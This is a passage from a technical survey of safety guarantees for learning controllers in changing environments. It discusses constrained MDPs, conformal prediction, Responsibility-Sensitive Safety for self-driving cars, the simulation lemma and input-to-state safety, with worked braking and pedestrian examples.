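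Their theorem also requires the designer to know either how much the constraint and the transitions vary between restarts, or a margin by which some policy satisfies the constraint in every episode. With a known margin and finitely many states, the total violation over M episodes grows no faster than M^(2/3), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Without those factors, the bound is 100 after 1,000 episodes and 10,000 after a million. The bound on the average violation per episode therefore falls from 0.1 to 0.01, but if each unit of violation is a collision, the total number of collisions can keep rising.

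Ding and Lavaei acknowledge that single episodes may violate the constraint. Their method is meant for problems such as energy supply, where supply and demand only need to balance in the long run. It would be dangerous in a car, because the algorithm also resets its policy at intervals and then chooses every action uniformly at random.

### Zero violation on average

Wei, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithms for Non-stationary CMDPs*, prove zero constraint violation in the same setting, and one version of their algorithm does not require a known variation budget. "Zero" refers to the expected sum over all episodes, so safe episodes can cancel unsafe ones, as in Kalagarla and colleagues' result. If the limit is 0.01 collisions per episode, a car with no collision risk in 900 episodes and a 10 per cent risk in each of the other 100 has zero violation by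 this definition.

The theorem also requires a minimum number of episodes. For the earlier car with 100 states and four brake settings, ten-step episodes and a margin of 1, that minimum is more than 10⁵⁹ episodes. Constants in such proofs are usually very loose, so the algorithm may do well much sooner, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

The algorithms of Ding and Lavaei and of Wei and colleagues allow for drift by planning optimistically. If the estimated skid probability is 20 per cent, give or take 4, a cautious learner plans for 24, while these algorithms plan as if it were 16. Optimism makes the learner try things and correct itself, which keeps the long-run totals low but leads to violations along the way.

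Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints*, object to letting safe episodes offset violations, because avoiding one collision does not repair an earlier crash. Their algorithm is also optimistic, but they count only the violations. The total violation over T episodes is then of the order of √T + C, where C is the sum of how far each episode's average rewards and costs are from one fixed reference. If a cost jumps from 0 to 1 halfway through 10,000 episodes, the variation budget is 1, but C is 5,000. The bound then allows violations to grow in proportion to the number of episodes.

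This theorem also requires the transition probabilities to stay fixed. It could cover driving in a city that changes its speed limits, but not driving a car whose brakes wear out. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026) studies the simpler problem with a single state and seeks bounds that get worse only when the constraints change, no matter how much the rewards change.

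Some term like C is unavoidable. Mannor and colleagues proved in 2009 that if constraints can change arbitrarily, no algorithm can keep both lost reward and violations growing more slowly than T. They measured lost reward against the best fixed policy that meets the constraints on average. The algorithm in *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues, 2025) limits violations to the order of √T, with cancellation, but guarantees only a fraction ρ/(1 + ρ) of the best unconstrained reward. Here ρ is the margin by which some policy satisfies every constraint in every episode, at every state and action it visits. With a margin of 0.1, the fraction is 9 per cent.

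Learning is harder still when transitions can change arbitrarily. *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (2020) constructs a problem with two actions at each of H steps in which learning is as hard as finding the best of 2^H separate options, or about a million when H is 20. *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (2026) reduces this difficulty by allowing arbitrary changes only at a few fixed steps of each episode.

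### Forecasting performance

If change follows a trend, a learner can try to predict it. Suppose a policy stops a car on average 6 metres short of an obstacle in January, 5 in February and 4 in March. The average over the three months is 5 metres, but extending the trend gives 3 in April.

Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, build an algorithm called SPIN on this idea. It starts from a known safe policy and treats a new policy as safe if it will perform at least as well in a chosen future episode. The algorithm works as follows:

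1. Reweight each past episode to estimate how the new policy would have performed in it.
2. Fit a curve to these estimates and extend it to the future episode.
3. Randomly flip the signs of the errors around the curve many times, and use the results to compute a confidence interval for the forecast.
4. Do the same for the existing policy, and replace it only if the new policy's lower bound is above the existing policy's upper bound.

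The method assumes that every policy's performance follows a smooth curve of a given type. Chandak and colleagues first considered limiting the change in transition probabilities, but the resulting bound was too weak. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, a change of 0.0001 in these probabilities can alter performance by 0.99 per episode, where performance ranges from −100 to 100.

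SPIN was tested on a simulated recommender system whose users' interests changed at three speeds. A failure meant replacing the safe policy with a worse one, and the target failure rate was 5 per cent. SPIN failed in 4.7 to 6.6 per cent of cases. A similar method that ignored the change failed in 19.8 per cent of cases at the slowest speed and 11.9 per cent at the fastest. Fast change made that method's estimates so noisy that it seldom replaced the safe policy. Under slow change, the estimates were less noisy but still wrong, so it chose a worse policy more often. A designer therefore can't assume that slow change is harmless.

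SPIN's confidence intervals are correct only in the limit of unlimited data, which may explain why it slightly exceeded the target. The guarantee also only compares the new policy with the old one, so if worn brakes make both crash equally often, the new one still counts as safe. Chandak and colleagues state that there is no guarantee after an abrupt change, and they also exclude changes caused by the controller's own actions.

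Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, instead forecasts the latent context, such as traffic density on the next trip. The method puts an error region around the forecast and accepts only plans that keep enough distance from other vehicles for every context in that region. It substantially reduced collisions in simulated driving. The safety analysis requires calibrated forecasts and a context that follows a predictable pattern from one trip to the next. It also requires the context to stay constant during each trip, so it does not cover a downpour that starts halfway through.

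### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, give a guarantee that needs no limit on the change. Their method is the adaptive conformal prediction that Zhou and colleagues use for robots. After each prediction, it updates the error level α_t that sets the width of the next interval:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

Here α is the target miss rate, γ is the step size, and err_t is 1 if the last interval missed the true value and 0 otherwise. A lower α_t means a wider interval. If α_t falls below zero, the interval becomes infinitely wide and cannot miss, so α_t rises again. α_t therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ, which limits how far the total number of misses can be from its target. If α_t starts at α = 0.05 and γ is 0.005, the miss rate over T predictions differs from 5 per cent by at most 191/T, whatever the data are.

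For a car that makes ten predictions a second, this bound takes 32 minutes to come within one percentage point. Gibbs and Candès tested the method on share prices, including those of the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. Its coverage stayed near the 90 per cent target, while fixed intervals fell far short. But these figures are averages over 500 trading days, so they do not show what happened on the worst day.

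Gibbs and Candès also prove a result about single predictions for data that follow a hidden random process, but it is useful only if the changes are very small. If the ideal value of α_t moves by an average of 0.0001 per step, the bound allows a typical error of 16 percentage points in the miss rate at a given step, even in their most favourable case.

If a brake line bursts while α_t is 0.05 and every finite interval misses the new deceleration, each miss lowers α_t by 0.00475, so the interval becomes infinite after 11 misses. At 20 m/s, the car travels 22 metres in that time. The interval then contains every possible deceleration, including zero, so the controller cannot show that any braking point is safe. With γ = 0.05, two misses are enough, but two misses in quick succession also make the interval infinite when nothing is wrong with the brakes.

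## People and other agents who react to the controller

Pedestrians and other drivers respond to what a car does, whereas brakes wear out and rain falls however it drives. A learner that adopts a new policy may therefore change its own environment, and the data it collected under the old policy may no longer describe that environment.

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, write a pedestrian's next state as

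y⁺ = f(y, x, u, ν)

Here y is the pedestrian's current state, x and u are the car's state and action, and ν stands for the pedestrian's intentions. A designer who knew f could treat this as ordinary dynamics with a larger state. Usually she has only recordings, which cover just the situations that the old policy created. People also react to what they expect a car to do next, which they may have learned from its earlier trips. The same state and action can then lead to different results under two policies, so no single f describes both.

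### A slower policy that causes a crash

Suppose a car passes a crossing at 15 m/s, and in 1,000 recorded approaches with somebody waiting at the kerb, nobody steps out. The designer can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 0.3 per cent of pedestrians would. She then introduces a policy that slows the car to 10 m/s near the crossing. Some pedestrians take the lower speed as a sign that the car is letting them cross, and step out when it is 7 metres away. Braking at 6 m/s², the car needs 8.3 metres to stop, so it hits them at 4 m/s. The designer's estimate was correct for the old policy but doesn't apply to the new one, because pedestrians respond to the car's speed.

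Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) argue in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* that a car's makers would have to drive it about 30 billion miles to show that it causes at most one death per billion hours. Because other drivers react to how the car behaves, any change to its planning software could invalidate the result, and the makers would have to start again. A simulator doesn't solve this problem, because it may predict one policy's accident rate almost perfectly and still fail to show that a rare manoeuvre by another policy confuses human drivers.

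### Worst-case motion

A designer can avoid predicting how people will react by using an uncertainty set that includes every motion within their physical limits. The guarantee then holds under any change to the controller's policy, because those limits, such as a pedestrian's top running speed, don't depend on the policy.

Guaranteeing safety against everything a person might do is very restrictive. Suppose a pedestrian can run at 5 m/s and might set off at any moment, and a car 4.5 metres long brakes at 6 m/s². Once the car is too close to stop, it must get past before the pedestrian can reach its path. At a constant speed of v m/s, this takes v/12 + 4.5/v seconds. The shortest time is 1.22 seconds, at 7.3 m/s, and the pedestrian can cover 6.1 metres in that time. The car can therefore never pass anyone standing less than 6.1 metres from its path, which rules out most city streets.

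Worst-case safety may be impossible on a motorway at any speed. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a car surrounded by other cars cannot ensure that none of them hits it. A car can be certain of never being surrounded only if it stays off the road.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the driver-assistance company Mobileye propose assuming less than the physical worst case. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into formulas. A car that follows RSS should never cause an accident, though it may still be in one.

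For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum safe gap is

d = v₁t + at²/2 + (v₁ + at)²/(2b) − v₂²/(2B)

or zero if the result is negative. The speeds of the following and leading cars are v₁ and v₂, and t is the follower's reaction time. During this time the follower may accelerate by up to a, and afterwards it brakes by at least b. The leading car brakes by at most B.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, t is 1 second, a is 2 m/s², b is 4 m/s² and B is 8 m/s². The follower covers 21 metres while it reacts, reaches 22 m/s and needs another 60.5 metres to stop. The leading car stops in 25 metres, so the minimum safe gap d is 56.5 metres. Whenever the gap falls below d, the follower must react and brake as the formula assumes until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a follower that does this never hits the car in front. *Slow Down, Move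 Over* (2023) proves the same for RSS in the direction of travel, using a theorem prover.

If the leading car brakes at 10 m/s², it stops in 20 metres and the follower needs a gap of 61.5 metres. With a gap of only 56.5 metres, the follower can hit it at up to 6.3 m/s. In practice, the follower may avoid the collision because the gap allows for it accelerating while it reacts. If it holds its speed instead, it stops with 6.5 metres to spare. An error about the follower's own brakes is more serious. If its braking rate b is really 3 m/s² and the leading car brakes at 8 m/s², the follower needs 76.7 metres, and with the same 56.5-metre gap it can hit the leading car at 11 m/s.

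The follower cannot know how hard the car in front can brake. Assuming a very high braking rate B covers every possibility, but the formula then treats every leading car as already stationary and requires a gap of 81.5 metres in this example. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values so that all drivers can rely on the same assumptions.

### What counts as reasonably foreseeable

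The engineering organisation IEEE has a standard, 2846-2022, for making such assumptions explicit. According to the working group's web page, *VT/ITS/ADS Behavioral Safety*, the standard defines the minimum assumptions about "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour by other road users that a safety model must consider in each of a set of driving scenarios.

IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) illustrates the idea with a driver approaching a pedestrian. The driver must choose between allowing for a sudden sideways jump into the road and relying on experience of what pedestrians usually do. Allowing for the jump again means that the car can't pass anybody within 6.1 metres.

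Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) applied the standard's method to driving scenarios and expressed the resulting assumptions as numerical limits on motion. A companion document, IEEE's *Recommended Practice for the Application of Assumptions on Reasonably Foreseeable Behavior* (2024), describes how to choose and validate the values. The working group warns that following it does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

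Explicit assumptions are easier to dispute and to check after a crash. If the agreed limit on braking was 8 m/s² and the leading car braked at 10 m/s², investigators know which assumption failed. But the behavior that can be expected of other drivers may also depend on the controlled car, so limits measured among human drivers may not hold around a car that drives differently from them.

### Predicting people with a confidence parameter

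A robot can be less cautious if it predicts what people will do, provided that it notices when its predictions are poor. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, apply an idea similar to the earlier quadrotor test to people. Their robot assumes that a person is walking towards some goal, and gives each possible step u from position x a probability proportional to

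e^(βQ(x, u))

where Q is higher for steps on a shorter route to the goal. If β is high, the person almost always takes the best step. If β is zero, every step is equally likely. Fisac and colleagues treat β as the robot's confidence in its model, and update it by Bayes' rule after every observation.

For example, suppose a person 10 metres from the goal can step 1 metre forwards, backwards, left or right. A step to the left has a probability of about 0.003 per cent if β is 10, and 25 per cent if β is 0.05. If the robot initially considers both values equally likely, seeing one such step makes 0.05 about 9,000 times as likely as 10. The robot then predicts that the person could go almost anywhere, and keeps its distance.

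Fisac and colleagues recorded 16 people walking and replayed the recordings to a simulated quadcopter. When people walked around a coffee spill that the robot didn't know about, the adaptive version almost always kept a safe distance, while versions with a fixed β came closer. The recorded people couldn't react to the quadcopter, and the method assumes that people never do. Fisac and colleagues argue that somebody who does react will tend to avoid a collision, which is usually true, although two people meeting in a corridor sometimes step to the same side.

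The stated risk is also too low. The planner limits the probability of a collision to 1 per cent at the most dangerous moment, and uses this as the risk of the whole path. If a path has ten such moments, the total risk could be as high as 10 per cent. Fisac and colleagues note that frequent replanning helps, but they don't prove how much.

A planner that assumes other drivers ignore it cannot anticipate a driver who stops for it. In April 2025, a robotaxi from Zoox, an Amazon company, collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas, injuring no one. According to Claims Journal (2025), the robotaxi predicted that the car would drive on, so it slowed down and steered right, but the car had stopped to yield to it. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, Zoox states that above 40 mph its vehicles could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" of another vehicle's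 behaviour. NHTSA lists 270 affected vehicles, and Zoox had updated those on public roads by 17 April.

### Conformal regions for moving agents

Conformal prediction needs no model of people's goals. In *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022) train a neural network to predict where pedestrians will walk, and measure its errors on separate recordings. The controller keeps the robot outside a circle around each predicted position. To limit the total failure probability over 20 time steps to 5 per cent, they allow 0.25 per cent per step. With 2,000 recordings, the radius for each step is the 1,996th smallest error.

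Lindemann and colleagues' theorem assumes the robot's actions do not change how pedestrians move. They consider this approximately true of a car that drives conservatively, but concede that it may fail when a robot gets too close to somebody. In a driving simulator, the car broke the distance constraint in one of 100 runs, fewer than the five the theorem allows. The test used pedestrian trajectories collected beforehand, so the assumption held by design. The planner could also relax the constraint when it found no solution, which the theorem does not cover.

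Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, note that other conformal planners make the same assumption, including one Dixit and colleagues published in 2023. That planner uses adaptive conformal prediction, so it can respond to a change in a pedestrian's behaviour only after the old prediction region has failed.

### Recalibrating after each change of policy

A robot's safety margin can affect the prediction errors it is meant to cover. Suppose a car stays r metres away from a pedestrian's predicted path, in addition to a fixed minimum distance. With a smaller margin, the car passes closer and the pedestrian swerves more. Suppose also that the margin needed to cover 90 per cent of pedestrians is 1.8 − 0.5r metres. With a margin of 2 metres, the designer measures a required margin of 0.8 metres and adopts it. The required margin then rises to 1.4 metres, so the new margin is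 too small.

Binny and Dixit repeat the procedure, collecting data under the current controller, recalibrating and updating the controller until the margin settles. In the example, the margin goes from 2 metres to 0.8, 1.4, 1.1 and 1.25, approaching 1.2. They prove that the process converges if each change causes a smaller one in the next round. If each metre of margin changed the required radius by more than a metre, the swings would grow instead. In simulations, their method improved success rates by up to 9.6 per cent compared with other conformal methods. But the guarantee applies only to the final margin. Before reaching it, the car in the example drives with margins of 0.8 and 1.1 metres, which are both too small.

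Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues aim for safety in every round. They add to the measured radius the most that the change of policy could alter the pedestrian's path. Let κ be a limit on how much the required radius can change per metre of margin. If the measured radius q is no larger than the current margin r, the next margin is

(q + κr)/(1 + κ)

With q = 0.8, r = 2 and κ = 0.5, this gives 1.2 metres, which is exactly enough. If the designer wrongly believes that κ is 0.2, it gives 1.0 metre, but pedestrians require 1.3 metres.

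In a simulation with one car and one pedestrian, this rule met its 90 per cent target throughout. When the car simply adopted the measured radius, coverage fell to almost zero in the early rounds. In a second simulation, with five other drones, every method avoided all collisions because those drones had learned to avoid collisions themselves. Poor coverage therefore doesn't always lead to a crash.

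The method needs a first margin that is known to be safe and a value of κ below 1. Calculating κ from Lipschitz constants can give a value too large to use. Suppose the car acts every 0.1 seconds, and moving either the car or the pedestrian by 1 metre changes the pedestrian's next step by at most 0.1 metres. Over 50 steps, the paper's formula then allows a change of 1 m/s in the car's plan to move the pedestrian by 582 metres. The designer would therefore have to estimate κ from data, and the guarantee would depend on that estimate.

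Both methods also assume that small changes in the car's behaviour have small effects, but a small change can make a pedestrian cross instead of wait. Suppose the prediction is wrong by 0.5 metres for people who wait and by 5 metres for those who cross. As long as 9 per cent cross, a radius of 0.5 metres is enough to cover 90 per cent of pedestrians. If a slightly slower approach leads 11 per cent to cross, the required radius rises to 5 metres.

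### Modelling the other agent as a player

Game-theoretic planners model how the other agent will react to the car. They assume that the agent has its own goals and chooses its best response to the car's plan, and they take that response into account when choosing the plan.

Suppose a car wants to merge in front of a driver on a motorway. Letting it in would delay the driver by a second, which he would much prefer to a collision. If the car commits first, his best response is to brake, so the model predicts that the car can merge into any gap that leaves him room to do so. This prediction doesn't rely on earlier drivers having faced the same manoeuvre, which is an advantage over recorded data. But it depends on the driver seeing the car, understanding what it is doing and weighing the delay against the danger as the model assumes. If one driver in 1,000 is looking at his phone, about one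 such merge in 1,000 may end in a crash.

If neither side commits first, the game has two stable outcomes. Either the driver lets the car in, or the car waits. Either outcome is rational if both sides expect it, but if each side expects the other to give way, both keep going. The designer therefore has to know what the driver expects the car to do, as well as what the driver wants.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues write that planners that model interaction perform better in practice than those that ignore it, but do not guarantee safety. A designer could add a guarantee by requiring the plan to stay safe under every response within agreed limits, but the guarantee would come from those limits rather than from the model of interaction.

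| Treatment | What it assumes about the other agent | Does the guarantee survive a change of policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case motion | Obeys physical limits | Yes |
| RSS | Stays within agreed limits, such as braking at no more than 8 m/s² | Yes, if every reaction stays within the limits |
| Prediction with a confidence parameter | Pursues a modelled goal, more or less reliably, and ignores the robot | Only if people really do ignore the robot |
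| Conformal regions, calibrated once | Behaves as in the recordings | Only if people ignore the robot |
| Conformal regions, recalibrated with a correction | Reacts to small changes of policy by a limited amount | Yes, if that limit is correct |
| Game-theoretic model | Has known goals and expectations and responds rationally | There is usually no guarantee to begin with |

### Drivers who learn that the car yields

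People also learn from repeated encounters, and some may exploit what they learn. For example, a driver could cut into the middle of the 56.5-metre gap that the car keeps at 20 m/s, leaving 26 metres between his car and the one behind. RSS has a rule against reckless cutting in, so he may be responsible. But if he then brakes at 8 m/s², the car behind can hit him at up to 15.6 m/s.

The car responds by dropping back. If it travels 2 m/s slower than the traffic, it needs about 15 seconds to restore the gap, and another driver may then move into it. Suppose this happens once an hour when the car is new, and 60 times an hour after drivers have noticed that it always yields. The car then spends about 15 minutes of every hour too close to the vehicle in front, up from 15 seconds. Its software, its brakes and the theorem have not changed, but the theorem's starting condition fails far more often.

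With a shorter gap, fewer drivers would cut in, but the car would always be too close to the one ahead. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make usefulness an explicit aim of RSS partly because overly defensive driving confuses other drivers and blocks traffic. A designer who estimates the rate of cut-ins from a short trial could greatly underestimate the risk, because the trial may end before drivers have learned how the car behaves.

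### Several learners at once

If the other agents are learning programs, each one is part of the environment that the others are trying to learn. Suppose two companies' cars often meet at a narrow bridge, and both companies update their software every Sunday. Last week, the cars always stopped for each other. Each company concludes from thousands of these encounters that the other's cars will stop, so it programs its own to drive on. On Monday, two of the cars collide. The data supported both predictions, but they became false when each company changed its software based on the same prediction about the other.

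Limits on drift do not help much here, because how fast the dynamics change depends on how fast the other programs learn. *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* proves a hardness result for an opponent that can change its behaviour in this way.

Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, study a milder case, in which robots work together and adjust only their safety margins. They simulated teams of three ground vehicles and three drones that had to hold a formation while avoiding obstacles. The robots updated their margins ten times, once every 300 missions. The goal was for all three drones and at least two of the ground vehicles to stay within their error bounds in at least 90 per cent of missions.

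When each robot recalibrated alone, the drones fell below the target after the fifth update. Cherenson and Panagou attribute this to the robots' influence on one another, but part of the shortfall may arise because three drones that each meet a 90 per cent target independently all meet it together in only 73 per cent of missions. A better test is a version that calibrated the whole team together but ignored how the new margins affected the robots' behaviour. It also fell below the target, and more of its robots hit obstacles after the first update.

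Cherenson and Panagou's full method kept both groups above 90 per cent. It adds a correction for how much a change in the margins can increase the errors, so the designer must supply a limit on that effect. The robots must also follow the same procedure and exchange results with their neighbours. A company can require this of its own fleet, but not of its competitors' cars or human drivers.

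## What a guarantee about a wrong model is worth

Many of the failures described so far have the same cause. The theorem was correct, but the true dynamics lay outside its uncertainty set. A sceptic can turn this into a general argument:

1. Every safety guarantee for a learning controller depends on coverage.
2. Nobody ever knows for certain that coverage holds.
3. If coverage fails, the theorem implies nothing about what the controller will do.
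4. Therefore the guarantee gives no assurance.

### Testing the premises

The first premise is nearly true. Fisac and colleagues call it the fundamental limitation of any model-based safety analysis. Safe-BOCP avoids this limitation, but only by permitting failures.

The second premise is true, but it is also true of the steel in a bridge. Suppose a designer is 98 per cent sure that a car's braking deceleration b is at least 6 m/s², and her theorem limits the probability of failure to 1 per cent if it is. She can then put the car's overall probability of failure at no more than about 3 per cent. The sceptic's conclusion therefore doesn't follow, because the theorem still gives her assurance, though only as much as her evidence for coverage supports. Improving the theorem's 1 per cent to one in a million would only lower her total to 2.0001 per cent. Fiedler and colleagues showed with SafeOpt's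 invalid norm bounds that the danger is also real in practice.

The third premise is true of the theorem as stated, but another theorem may cover the case. A car that plans for b = 6 and brakes at the last moment from 20 m/s hits the obstacle at 2.6 m/s if b is really 5.9, and at 14 m/s if b is 3. The original theorem does not distinguish between these cases. The main reply to the sceptic is that safety can degrade gradually as the model gets worse, and that mathematicians can sometimes prove how gradually it does so.

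### How small errors add up

For random dynamics, the standard result is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002. If the model's next-state distribution is within ε of the true one in total variation for every state and action, the lemma bounds how much a policy's results can differ between the model and reality.

To derive it for failures, imagine running the policy in both at once from the same state. Two distributions that differ by ε share 1 − ε of their probability, so we can draw the two next states in a way that makes them identical with probability at least 1 − ε. As long as the states are identical, the policy takes the same action in both runs and the same reasoning applies to the next step. The runs stay identical for T steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^T. One run can fail without the other only if they have separated, so the two failure probabilities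 differ by at most

1 − (1 − ε)^T ≤ Tε

With ε = 0.001, the probability of a safety violation in a 100-step task is at most 10 percentage points higher than the model predicts. Over 1,000 steps, which is 100 seconds for a car that acts ten times a second, Tε is 1, so the bound is uninformative. The sharper expression on the left gives 63 per cent, which is hardly more useful.

To add at most one in a million to the failure probability over 10,000 steps, or 17 minutes of driving, ε must be no larger than 10⁻¹⁰. To be 95 per cent sure that an event the model rules out has a probability below 10⁻¹⁰ per step, an engineer would need to observe 30 billion steps without the event, or 95 years of driving.

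A better proof cannot tighten the bound in general, because Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, construct a pair of systems that reaches it exactly. If the example were about a car, a safe car would stay safe forever in the model but crash with probability ε at every step in reality. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that improvements have to come from how designers train the model.

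The bound is looser for a limit on total cost, because once the real and modeled trajectories separate, the cost of every later step can differ. If each step can cost up to 1, the usual form of the lemma allows a difference of εT(T − 1)/2 over T steps. For ε = 0.001 and 100 steps, this is almost 5, which is too large to guarantee that the total cost stays within a budget of 1.

The guarantee is tighter if the model is accurate wherever the policy goes. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version of the lemma that averages the error over the states and actions the policy visits in the model. Suppose a car's model is exact in ordinary driving but has an error of 0.001 during hard braking, which takes up 25 steps of a 1,000-step trip. The failure probability can then differ between the model and reality by at most 2.5 percentage points. But the designer has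 to know the error during hard braking, where she probably has the least data.

Total variation also exaggerates small physical errors. If b is 7.9 instead of 8, a car at 20 m/s slows to 19.21 m/s in the next 0.1 seconds instead of 19.20. Without noise, the two predictions don't overlap, so ε is 100 per cent. Even if each new speed has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s, ε is about 4 per cent, and Tε is about 100 per cent over the 25 steps of a single stop.

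### Input-to-state safety

Control engineers have a counterpart for such cases that measures an error's size instead of its probability. Suppose a controller commands a certain deceleration and the car delivers it with an error that may vary over time but never exceeds δ m/s². Kolathaya and Ames (2018), in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*, call a set of states input-to-state safe if, despite such errors, the system never leaves a slightly larger set. The extra size shrinks to zero as δ does.

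The method uses a barrier function h, which is positive inside the safe set and zero on its edge. If the controller never lets h fall faster than a rate proportional to h, the system stays inside the set, because the allowed rate shrinks to zero as h does. The proof assumes the car carries out every command exactly.

Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions*, give an example that can be read as a car approaching an obstacle. Here h is the distance to the obstacle in metres minus the distance the car covers in one second at its current speed, and the car is in the safe set when h ≥ 0. Their controller stops the car 1 metre from the obstacle. When they add a braking error that swings between −3 and 3 m/s², the car repeatedly leaves the safe set. They then add a constant extra deceleration a to every command,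 after which h never falls below −δ²/(4a), where δ is the maximum size of the braking error.

| Extra deceleration a | Lowest possible h when δ = 3 | Where the car stops if there is no error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s² | −2.25 m | 2 m from the obstacle |
| 10 m/s² | −0.225 m | 11 m from the obstacle |

The designer doesn't have to know δ to build this controller. The formula gives a limit for every δ, however large. But the correction reduces performance, and the car with the stronger correction stops 11 metres away. Alan and colleagues reduce this loss by making the correction strongest at the edge of the safe set and weaker inside it, and they apply the method to a cruise controller for a heavy truck. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) applies input-to-state safety to humanoid robots.

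A controller that is safe without errors may not degrade gradually as errors grow, so designers have to build that property in. Kolathaya and Ames give the example of a system whose state x changes at the rate −x + x²u, where u is the control input and x must not exceed 2. If the controller applies u = 0 and there is no error, the system is safe because x shrinks towards zero. But if x starts at 2, it still shrinks with a constant error of 0.49 in u, and grows without limit with an error of 0.51. If the controller instead applies u = −x², x never exceeds 2 + δ²/4, where δ is the size of the error. For an error of 0.51, that limit is about 2.07.

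The correction also needs spare control power, but Alan and colleagues' theorem puts no limit on the input. A car that waits until it must brake at full force has no braking force left to add if its brakes turn out to be weak. Planning to brake at 6 m/s² with brakes that can deliver 8 would leave 2 m/s² in reserve.

### Optimisation looks for the model's mistakes

The sceptic can answer that a learner chooses a policy because it looks good in the model, and a policy can look good because the model is wrong about it. The learner therefore doesn't encounter model errors at random.

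Suppose a designer uses a model to estimate the risk of 1,000 policies. Each policy actually fails 2 per cent of the time, and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. The errors average out to zero, but the policy with the lowest estimate will appear to fail only about 0.4 per cent of the time. If the designer picks that policy, she will underestimate its risk by a factor of five.

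*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can happen even when every simulator is close to reality. In its example, a controller makes one choice and then stays forever in one of two states, one that earns reward and incurs cost and one that does neither. The table uses an error of 10 percentage points, but the example works for any error up to 25 points, however small.

| Probability of ending in the costly state | Riskier action | Safer action |
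|---|---|---|
| In every simulator | 60% | 50% |
| In reality | 70% | 60% |
| Highest probability the budget allows | 60% | 60% |

An optimiser chooses the riskier action because that action earns more reward and just meets the limit in simulation. In reality, the riskier action breaks the limit, and only the safer one would have met it.

This objection does not apply to the simulation lemma if ε is a true upper limit on the model's error for every state and action, since the lemma then covers whichever policy the optimiser picks. An average error measured on old data does not cover every policy, so *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents a second version of the lemma with an extra term for how far the new policy departs from the one that collected the data. The more the learner improves on the old policy, the larger this term can become.

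### Learners work near the boundary

A learner also tends to operate where errors do the most harm. Fisac and colleagues' backup normally takes over only at the edge of the safe set, so a car rewarded for arriving early has an incentive to go right up to that edge.

A cautious driver travelling at 20 m/s who brakes 40 metres from an obstacle stops in time as long as the braking deceleration b is at least 5 m/s². If the designer believes b is 8, she can overestimate it by up to 3 m/s² without anyone noticing. A learner with the same belief brakes at 25 metres, which is the full stopping distance when b is 8, so even slightly weaker brakes cause a crash. Years of cautious driving without a collision therefore don't show that the model is accurate enough for the learner.

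### Safety layers that share a model

Designers often combine a filter that checks actions, a backup controller and a monitor, hoping that one will work when another fails. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that the probability of all the redundant components failing is the product of their individual failure probabilities only if the failures are independent.

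Suppose each of the three layers fails in one dangerous situation out of 100. If the failures are independent, all three fail together in one situation out of a million. But suppose all three rely on a braking figure from dry roads, and this makes them fail together in one situation out of 200. The combined failure rate is then at least 5,000 times higher than if the failures were independent.

Testing the backup separately on a track reduces this problem. A monitor like the one on the quadrotor also reduces it, unless the backup computes its response from the model that the monitor has just shown to be wrong.

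### From simulators to real robots

Designers who train a policy in simulation know that the simulator is wrong somewhere. A common precaution is domain randomisation, which trains one policy in many simulators with different values for quantities such as friction and mass. The policy then meets its cost limit on average over the simulators, but it may still exceed that limit on the real robot.

SPiDR, the algorithm by As and colleagues, adds a penalty to the cost wherever the simulators disagree about the next state. The theory behind it resembles the simulation lemma, but uses Wasserstein distance, so small physical errors count as small. The real cost is at most the average simulated cost plus

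γL/(1 − γ) × the average distance between simulated and real next states

where γ is the discount factor and L limits how fast the expected future cost can change between states. If γ is 0.99 and L is 1 per metre, a prediction error of one centimetre adds about 1 to the bound.

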